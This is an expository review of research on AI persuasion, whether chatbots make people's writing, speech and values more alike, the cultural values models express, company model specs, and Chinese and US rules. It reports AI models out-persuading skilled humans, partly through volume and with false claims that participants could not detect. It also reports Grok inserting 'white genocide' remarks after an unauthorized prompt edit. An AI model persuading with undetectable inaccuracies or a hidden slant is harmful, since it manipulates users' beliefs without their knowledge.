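Societies have always had preachers, campaigners and salespeople. If AI replaced them but were no more persuasive, it would contribute little to cultural change beyond making persuasion cheaper. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared AI with skilled human persuaders, who also communicated by text. Nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 conversations.

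Several leading AI models from different companies raised people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders. Ordinary members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. They had chosen the issues themselves, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

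Most of the debaters tried again after spending eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54% more factual claims than before but were not significantly more persuasive.

The AI's advantage came from speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers forced the AI to write at human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell who had misled them, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the participant's sense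 that the partner had lied.

An advantage that comes from the volume of text should shrink when people read less. Participants in this paid study typically talked for 14 minutes, but people at home could stop reading after a paragraph or two.

Most persuasion trials measure only what people say they think, but earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment that measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. So conversations with AI can change behaviour, at least when the action is easy, immediate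 and cheap.

### How long the effects last

In one of the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

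Together, the two follow-ups suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly but a small part fades much more slowly. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, less than a hundredth of a point would have remained after ten months. It is striking that a 15-minute conversation still had any effect by then. The comparison between the follow-ups is rough, because the models and issues differed.

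A shift of two points on a 100-point scale is far from a new norm, but the part of the effect that fades slowly could accumulate over repeated conversations. Each conversation could also have less effect than the last, since people who already agree have less room to move. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. None of these trials tested repeated persuasion over several months, so they can't show which tendency is stronger.

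### From one conversation to a culture

Researchers instructed nearly all of these AI systems to change people's minds. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such instruction, and any slant in its answers is probably milder. But people may consult it every day on dozens of subjects, and the slant could be in the same direction for every user. The trials therefore probably overstate the effect of one ordinary conversation, but they don't set an upper limit on the effect of years of use. Wise and colleagues' results also show that opinions may change even after a neutral discussion, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so it's unclear whether the chatbot caused the change.

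The participants also heard only one side. Outside an experiment, someone who talks to a chatbot about immigration may then discuss it with a sceptical spouse or see a rival campaign's advertisement. Such opposition is least likely on questions that nobody campaigns about, such as how often to visit one's parents. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

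Small effects matter more for elections than for cultural norms. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Even a shift that lasts only a week can have permanent consequences if it happens just before the vote. A norm about marriage or religion, however, changes only if many people keep the new view and others learn it from them. The trials didn't measure whether participants repeated what they had heard to friends or children, or whether a friend's disapproval brought them back to their old view. Because the trials treated participants separately, they also don't show whether users of the same system grow more alike.

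A more informative trial would assign whole groups of friends or families to ordinary chatbots with different leanings for a year. It would measure their values and behavior during that year and for some time after they stopped using the chatbots. Finding a control group would be difficult because many people already use chatbots. Asking them to stop may not undo earlier influence, just as switching off X's ranking algorithm did not reverse its political effects. Researchers could instead compare two chatbots that lean in opposite directions. This would show how much the choice of chatbot matters, but it would miss any influence the two share.

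## Whether AI makes groups of people more alike

Researchers have to compare whole collections of texts or people to find out whether a system's users grow more alike. They have measured three different things and called them all homogenization: whether AI models give similar answers, whether people write and speak more alike when they use AI, and whether people's values are converging. Very few have studied values, where convergence matters most for pluralism.

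AI outputs, people's expression and people's beliefs don't always become uniform together. For example, if every chatbot produces much the same wedding toast, the outputs are uniform. If best men across the country then read those toasts aloud, expression becomes more uniform too. But the speakers and their guests may still disagree about whether marriage should last for life.

### What the models produce

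The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes an influential demonstration of the first kind of sameness. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Two metaphors dominated the answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek also produced some identical phrases when asked to describe an iPhone case. The researchers called this the "Artificial Hivemind".

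People also compare time to a river, so the finding means little without a human comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025) made that comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same* by giving 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. The first was to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. The second was to take a starting word, such as "candle", and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The third was to name ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible.

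Individually, the models were at least as original as the people, but their answers resembled one another much more than the people's answers did. The similarity was not just due to some models sharing a developer, since the main statistical tests used seven models from seven developers. A shared prose style could not explain it either, because the tests asked for words and short phrases. Telling the models to be more creative increased the variety only slightly. Someone who switches to a rival chatbot for a fresh idea may therefore gain less than they expect, although these models were from 2024 or earlier.

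The facts that AI models give can be as uniform as their ideas. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, wording the request for each topic in 200 ways. The topics included democracy, nuclear weapons, and historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Software then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

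Their measure of diversity, borrowed from ecology, is roughly the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If a model makes four claims about the Berlin Wall equally often, it scores 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, it scores about 2.6, because a reader will mostly see that one claim.

GPT-5 gave the most varied answers of any model, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7% higher, and the true gap is probably larger because the web pages were a less complete sample. Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Answers were also more varied when models consulted web pages first than when they relied on their training alone. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more.

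How much the gap with Google matters depends on what people would otherwise read. Few people read 40 web pages about the Berlin Wall, and someone who used to stop at the first result might see more variety by asking a chatbot several questions. The measure also counts false claims as variety, so some of the small models' advantage could be mistakes. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be weighed alongside accuracy.

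A more basic objection is that the usual way of measuring similarity can overstate it. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how close two lists are. Two answers to the same question can score as very similar because they share a topic, even if they make different points. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85 out of 1, but the raters gave it only 2 out of 5. Comparing answers sentence by sentence matched the raters' judgements of meaning better than comparing whole answers (a correlation of 0.61 versus 0.42).

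Qiu, Hu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, including sentence content, vocabulary, headings and opening phrases. For each measure they calculated

N = (R − B) / (R − W)

where W is the average difference between two answers by the same model to the same question, B is the average difference between answers by two models to the same question, and R is the average difference between answers picked at random from all the questions. If N is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. If N is 0, their answers to one question differ as much as randomly picked answers.

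With embeddings, R was 0.895, B was 0.176 and W was 0.101, so N was about 0.91 and the models look almost interchangeable. But N was 0.34 for a measure of shared wording and 0.12 for opening phrases, so the models' responses were similar in content but different in wording. This corrects *Artificial Hivemind* more than it refutes it, because N was still 0.81 when Qiu, Hu and colleagues matched content sentence by sentence. Shared content matters more for culture than shared wording.

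The same study found that between 2024 and 2026, individual models' answers became more uniform, but models did not become more like one another. The similarity among a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures, increasing on 17 of them. The difference between models changed significantly on 21 measures, increasing on 14 of them.

This seems to conflict with the rising diversity that Wright and colleagues found. That may partly be because they varied the wording of each request, whereas Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared answers to identical prompts. A newer model could vary its answers more with the wording and still give nearly the same answer to identical prompts. The two studies also tested different models and measured different things. Either way, users who give a chatbot different questions and contexts will get more varied answers than users who paste in the same homework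 assignment.

### What people write and say

Software was making writing more predictable before chatbots existed. The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Kenneth Arnold in which people wrote photo captions, sometimes with a keyboard that suggested the next word. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and more predictable. After typing "a", writers often accepted "man" where they might have written "hitter" or "baseball player".

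The article also describes an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, who asked people to write essays on questions such as whether schools should teach mindfulness. Some wrote alone, some with GPT-3 and some with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback. The InstructGPT essays were more alike than the others, while the GPT-3 essays were about as varied as those written alone. The writers didn't seem to be suppressing their own voices, so the similarity probably came from the text InstructGPT supplied.

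If fine-tuning caused the sameness, it results partly from choices that companies could change. Qiu, Hu and colleagues studied two training pipelines and found that the later stages generally made answers more similar in meaning but had mixed effects on the similarity of wording and layout. There may therefore be no single setting that restores variety in all three.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, examines more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When language models polished and rewrote texts, they kept the main content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance is based on squared differences, so a typical text's distance from the average shrank by less, roughly 11% to 29%. This is still a large change for a tool people use to tidy their prose. These figures cover only texts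 that a model rewrote. The effect on a society's writing also depends on how many texts people give to models and how many of the changes they accept.

The models also strengthened patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppressed others. Readers lose some of the clues that writing gives about its author's identity and state of mind, which could affect hiring and medical diagnosis. This is also a problem for research on culture. If a thousand people with different outlooks have a chatbot polish their essays, a researcher who infers their values from the essays may conclude that they think alike.

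AI can change what people say about themselves as well as how they say it. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian and American participants wrote about subjects such as their favourite food and holiday, some with AI suggestions. The New Yorker's *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (2025) reports that the two groups' writing "became more similar" with AI and moved towards "Western norms". AI users most often named pizza as their favourite food and Christmas as their favourite holiday. An AI-generated essay about chicken biryani was likely to mention rich flavours and spices but leave out the nutmeg and lemon pickle.

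The result doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, because an Indian writer who accepts an AI's suggestion of "pizza" to finish a writing task may still prefer biryani. But people who read the essay will think its author prefers pizza. If enough essays are like this, readers may get a false idea of what is normal among people like themselves.

Another drawback of written text is that a word may come straight from a chatbot without entering the writer's vocabulary. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study since extended to April 2026. To help filter out scripted speech, they used a classifier that detected signs of spontaneity, such as hesitations and corrections.

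They first had ChatGPT edit texts that people had written before its release, to identify the words it favours. "Delve" was near the top of the list. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control by combining other words whose use had followed the same path before November 2022 and which ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected from the synthetic control. The rise was about 31% in business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts.

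"Delve" was part of a wider pattern. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the test with earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, they found no comparable change.

In an accompanying experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

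This is strong evidence that AI causes some changes in how people talk, even in conversations without it. It is weaker evidence of homogenization, because Yakura and colleagues measured how often people used particular words, not how much speakers differed from one another. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer, so people may have added "meticulous" to their vocabulary without giving up "careful". But if millions of people add the same few words, their speech has more in common than before.

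People who never use AI may be affected too. Zhivar Sourati, who studies the effect of language models on expression, told USC Dornsife that if many people around him spoke and thought a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same to seem credible. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that earlier tools mainly helped people store and find information, whereas language models also help them put thoughts into words and justify them. Uniform expression could then lead to uniform reasoning. This is plausible for someone who works out an opinion by drafting it with a chatbot, but less so for someone who has the chatbot tidy up an opinion they already hold.

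### What people value

There is much less evidence about values. Qiu and colleagues, who built the lock-in model (a different team from Qiu and Hu), searched real conversations for early signs of lock-in. They used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year, through a website that offered both models. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated.

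They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and general ones near the trunk. "Ramadan" and "Lent" might share a small branch about fasting, while "Ramadan" and "gun control" might meet only near the trunk. The diversity score depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages. It ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a branch of about 2,300 concepts. The main analysis was limited to the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

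Over the year, these value-related concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts, but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people learn to use a versatile tool for more purposes. They also considered whether some specialized work had moved from one model to the other, but doubted that this could explain such different trends in value-related concepts.

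A year-long trend can have many causes, such as a change in who visits the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend at a known date. Suppose diversity has been falling by one point a month and starts falling by three when the site switches to a new version of GPT. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, would change the slope gradually, so a sudden change on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused the extra two-point monthly decline.

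The data covered three such switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in value-related diversity bent downwards at all three. Most of the alternative measures showed the same bend at the GPT-4 switch and the first GPT-3.5 switch. At the second GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures bent significantly downwards, and one bent slightly upwards. Diversity among GPT-3.5 users could therefore rise over the whole year even though the rise weakened or reversed after an update.

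The bends might still reflect new users arriving rather than existing users changing. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the language they used and how long they had used the site. All six measures pointed towards lower diversity after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short (p = 0.07).

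These results are hard to interpret mainly because the study measured which subjects people raised, not which positions they took. A user who asks for arguments against abortion raises the same concept as a user who asks for arguments in favour of it. If a town that used to argue about a dozen issues began to argue only about abortion, and split into two hostile camps over it, the concepts people raised would become less diverse while their values moved further apart.

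Something else that happened at about the same time as a switch might have caused the bends. Even if the updates caused them, this would not show that there was a feedback loop. A new version might be better at programming or more reluctant to discuss politics, and either could change what people ask. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped and describe the evidence as early-stage. It is a reason to look harder for homogenization of values, but it can't establish that any has happened.

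They also propose better tests. An AI company could randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot and track them for longer. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, much as other researchers have reordered social media feeds.

### What people keep when the machine is gone

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* tested whether a strategy can outlast the machine that introduced it, using a puzzle and 1,155 participants. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed raised or lowered their score. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400. Most people avoid early losses, so they rarely find it.

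The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were people. The machines ran a simple learning algorithm that had practised on 1,000 networks, whereas the people had time for only six. Each new player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves before playing alone. The new players knew that some earlier players might be machines, but not which ones.

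In the all-human populations, only one of 600 players discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, at least one player in every later generation used it, including the last, which was four steps removed from the machines; the other six populations lost it. In the later generations of the mixed populations, 30% to 50% of players described the strategy in their own words, so many understood it rather than just copying moves.

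Some of the benefit was lost as it passed from one generation to the next. The mixed populations outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines, but by only about 229 in the last, although the second estimate is imprecise. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had a chain of teachers leading back to a machine, which shows how one superior source can displace the rest. The players had become more alike in an important respect, but it's hard to see this as a loss, because they had adopted something that worked better.

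Showing players the scores mattered a great deal. In an accompanying simulation, machines helped populations keep a hard-to-find strategy only if new players learned from the best scorer rather than from someone at random. Values have no such score, so a machine's values would have to spread in other ways, such as by people copying the majority or people they admire.

The podcast study supports this possibility, because "delve" spread without any obvious benefit to the people who used it. But some of the vocabulary soon receded, and the puzzle strategy lasted because it had a visible advantage. Neither study shows a value that came from a machine and then survived among people who had stopped using the machine.

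### Do people resist becoming alike?

Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, argues that culture resists homogenization and that people want to be distinctive. If something becomes too common, some people will drop it for that reason, as teenagers drop slang once their parents use it. Some writers now avoid words that sound like AI. On this view, measurements taken soon after a new technology arrives will overstate its long-run effect, because they capture the spread of a fashion but not the reaction against it.

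"Delve" fits this pattern. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the most recent months of the data, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT, and in a sample covering all subjects it was 35% below. The researchers suggest that people began to avoid the word after it became known as a sign of AI.

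However, OpenAI also changed its models. Later versions of GPT favour "delve" much less and even remove it when they edit text. If people pick up words from chatbots, this change alone could have reduced their use of "delve", perhaps to below the old level. We therefore can't tell from the decline how much of the correction came from people and how much from the company. This matters because a company that corrects a verbal habit after public mockery may not correct a political leaning that nobody has noticed.

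People can only avoid what they recognize. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention than "delve", have remained more common than expected. In the picture game, 97% of participants noticed nothing odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. An assumption about marriage or work would be harder to spot than an unusual verb, particularly if a person's friends had come to share it.

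Reacting against AI doesn't always restore variety either. If everyone drops "delve" in the same year, their vocabularies have again changed in the same way. This reaction can also disadvantage some groups. Language models help people write formal English as a second language, but Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to associate AI-sounding words with low skill. People who rely on a chatbot may not know which words to avoid, while fluent writers can easily replace them.

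Acerbi's argument is strongest for things people use to show who they are, such as slang, music and clothes. It may also apply to some values, since religious and political groups often define themselves against their rivals. But groups can stay distinct from one another while the people within each group become more alike, and this kind of distinctiveness does little to keep private habits from converging.

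### Measuring values directly

Repeated surveys of values could help settle the question much more than further studies of text. The World Values Survey and similar projects have asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, family and politics for decades, so they provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. If they also recorded how often people use AI, which system they use and what for, researchers could test whether heavy users' values are becoming more alike faster than other people's.

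The analysis would have to measure how much answers vary within each country as well as their average. For example, people in two countries might rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agree that grown children should take in their ageing parents, with an average of 8 in one country and 4 in the other. If both averages moved to 6 but people within each country disagreed as much as before, only the difference between the countries would be lost. If the averages stayed at 8 and 4 but nearly everyone moved close to their own country's average, the countries would still differ but people within each would be more alike. A single measure of worldwide diversity could fall in both cases, so it would not show which kind of diversity had been lost.

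Heavy AI users may be younger and better educated than average, and such people may have resembled one another across borders long before they used chatbots. Researchers would need to compare them with light users of similar age and education in the same country, and check whether the two groups were already changing differently before late 2022. Following the same individuals for several years would be better still. If people became more alike after they started using AI, and similar people who didn't start using it did not, AI would be a likely cause. Researchers could then check whether the change lasted after people stopped using AI or switched to a system with different leanings.

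Interviewers should collect the answers in person where possible, because people who fill in online surveys may ask a chatbot to answer for them. The data would then show convergence between chatbots instead of people. Because of this risk, Wenger and Kenett checked their results against creativity tests that people had completed in person before chatbots became common.

If non-users adapt to the people around them, as Sourati expects, comparing users with non-users would miss part of AI's effect. Surveys would therefore also have to compare whole communities that adopted AI at different times or to different degrees.

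## Which values AI systems carry and who sets them

If chatbots make people's values more alike, the direction of the change will depend on which values the chatbots express and who can alter them. Researchers study those values by giving models the questionnaires used to survey people, or by analysing what models tell users in real conversations. The two methods have produced quite different results.

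### Models on the map of the world's values

The usual questionnaire comes from the World Values Survey. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how ten of the survey's indicators place a country on a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The indicators cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the goals a country should put first and the qualities children should learn. Researchers reduce the answers to two scores. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular values. The other runs from concern with survival and security to concern with self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same questions, score its answers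 with the same formula and see which countries are nearest.

In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of cultural values covering 107 countries. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did the same with twelve models, including four from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map.

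It is less clear whose values these are. Nguyen and Ahmad told each model that it was a human being, in most versions an average or typical one. The answers may therefore reflect the model's picture of what a typical person believes, rather than what it would recommend. That would still matter for culture, because people who ask a chatbot what is normal would get a Western answer.

Models can estimate other societies' values more accurately than their default answers suggest. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries, asking each model to estimate how a population's answers would be distributed. When the question named no country, the models' positions on the map were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real ones. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre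 of the map, so guessing the world average every time would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

A user in Jordan who doesn't mention Jordan may therefore get the default. Writing in Arabic may not prevent this, since Daryani and colleagues cite research in which changing the language did not consistently reduce the Western skew. Even with the country named, three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

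The models were worse at describing change. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. Six countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases. Daryani and colleagues also estimate that the models' picture of a country lags 4.5 to 7 years behind its latest survey. This estimate is probably too high, because they matched each answer to the closest existing survey, so a random error could count as a lag but never as a lead.

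### How much the coordinates can bear

Survey answers also shift with the wording. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question in 30 versions, which varied the tone and the description of the respondent, and repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

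All three terms are standard deviations. The ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the typical difference between models, in 49 of 117 cases (42%). GPT-4o failed on six of ten questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one. A friendly or combative tone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units on Nguyen and Ahmad's scale, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

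This is a good reason not to rank chatbots by how secular they are. It is a weaker objection to the finding of a Western lean, because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries differ. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even with very little noise. Adding the two kinds of noise also makes the test too easy to fail. Two independent sources of 0.6 each add up to 1.2, but their combined standard deviation is only about 0.85. On the other hand, Nguyen and Ahmad could not measure Claude's random variation, so Claude's ratios are too low.

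Refusals are harder to correct for. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and the Arabic model, AceGPT, refused the one about national pride. These are among the questions that best distinguish one culture from another. As developers train models to be more careful about sensitive subjects, more answers will be missing from the map.

Even if a model's survey answers were perfectly stable, they might not predict the advice it gives. A model could rate obedience as unimportant in a child and still help a strict father write his house rules. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the survey's indicators into scenarios and converts the probability of the model's answer to the survey's scale. This is somewhat closer to real use, but researchers still invent the scenarios.

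In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026) raises a more basic objection. She argues that nobody can infer people's values from their behaviour or stated preferences without knowing what these mean to the people involved. Her example is the Balinese cockfight, where men bet large sums at even odds on a plainly outmatched bird. The bets express loyalty and save face, though an outsider sees a foolish gamble. If she is right, the objection applies to records of conversations as much as to questionnaires.

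### What Claude tells people

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) drew on 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts, then used Claude itself to label the values in each reply. This produced a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). People in any country would hope to find these values in a professional, and none of them corresponds to a question on the cultural map.

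Claude seldom opposed its users. In 64% of the conversations, the user was labeled as expressing a value that Claude could respond to. Claude supported that value in about two-thirds of these cases and resisted it in about one in twelve. Strong resistance occurred in 3% of all conversations, mostly when people wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques. A chatbot like this seems more likely to reinforce people's existing values than to change them. Chandra and colleagues' model showed that such reinforcement can push people apart.

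In 6.6% of conversations, Claude accepted the user's concern but suggested another way of looking at it. These cases are more interesting for culture, and they were concentrated in discussions of mental health and relationships. In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" was among the values that stood out most. Suppose a woman asks what to do about a mother-in-law who visits unannounced. Advice about boundaries treats the visits as an intrusion, but many families would consider it a duty to receive her. "Filial piety" is also on the list of values, but it is rare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives, and we can't tell from the list whether Claude gives both kinds of advice to the right people.

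In July 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Claude's values across models and languages*. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages, which Anthropic collected over two weeks in May, according to The Decoder. The researchers grouped the values into 339 categories and used those that tend to appear together to derive four scales, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution. After allowing for the task, the topic and the user's own values, they found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore come away with different impressions of how good it is.

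These differences are small compared with the variation from one conversation to the next, and the four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The scales also describe Claude's manner more than its views on religion, family or authority, so they neither confirm nor contradict the surveys. Another weakness of both studies is that they used Claude to judge Claude. Human reviewers of the 2025 study agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked, but reviewers checking whether a label fits may miss an assumption that no label describes.

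### What the companies say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is a long essay addressed partly to the model. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Although developers have experimented with public input, their own staff write these documents.

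OpenAI has changed its position on how its models may influence users. The first edition of its Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 OpenAI had replaced this with a section called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Unlike the old default, the new section lets a model try to talk someone out of a mistake.

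Anthropic takes a similar position. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone. This test suits deliberate persuasion, but it would not detect the kind of slant that Jakesch and colleagues built into their writing assistant if a model had picked it up in training, because the model wouldn't be trying to influence anyone.

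Anthropic and OpenAI both treat balance on contested questions as a default that customers can change. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives on political subjects and keep its own opinions on issues like abortion to itself. But an operator, a business that builds a product on Claude, can turn this balance off, for instance to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets users override the objective point of view, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Developers can also customize a great deal, but Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* explains that they may not present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. People who use a developer's app have no easy way to check whether the developer follows that rule.

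Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and avoid making people's views more alike. It considers reliance on AI healthy if people's trust responds to how reliable the AI is.

Anthropic admits that its approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions. For example, it prefers that people reach their own conclusions, while many religious and traditional communities think some questions are better left to scripture or elders. On the cultural map, valuing independence in children counts towards the secular end, and valuing obedience and faith towards the traditional end. Even a model that followed the constitution perfectly might seem to these communities to be promoting someone else's values.

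Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, but the three models in the July study still differed noticeably. Opus 4.7 warned users about risks more often, and Sonnet 4.6 was more encouraging. Anthropic attributes such differences partly to how it chose to train each model's character, so the published text leaves much of how a model behaves unspecified.

### What governments require

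China regulates the values in AI output directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A technical standard of February 2024 set tests for compliance. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of them had to be acceptable. The model could also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it ought to answer. Some of these were about China's political system and history, so a company could not comply by making its model avoid politics altogether.

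The United States has used its buying power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the visibility condition by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions. However, the only example of dogma in the order's definition of neutrality is diversity, equity and inclusion.

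The American order covers only what the government buys, so a company could sell the public a different version. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a firm that wants federal contracts may prefer to adjust the model everyone uses. The Chinese rules cover what the public uses, but only in mainland China. People in other countries can still use models that companies have adapted to either country's rules.

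### An edit to Grok

A company can also change a chatbot's answers without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization. It then began publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders could follow later changes.

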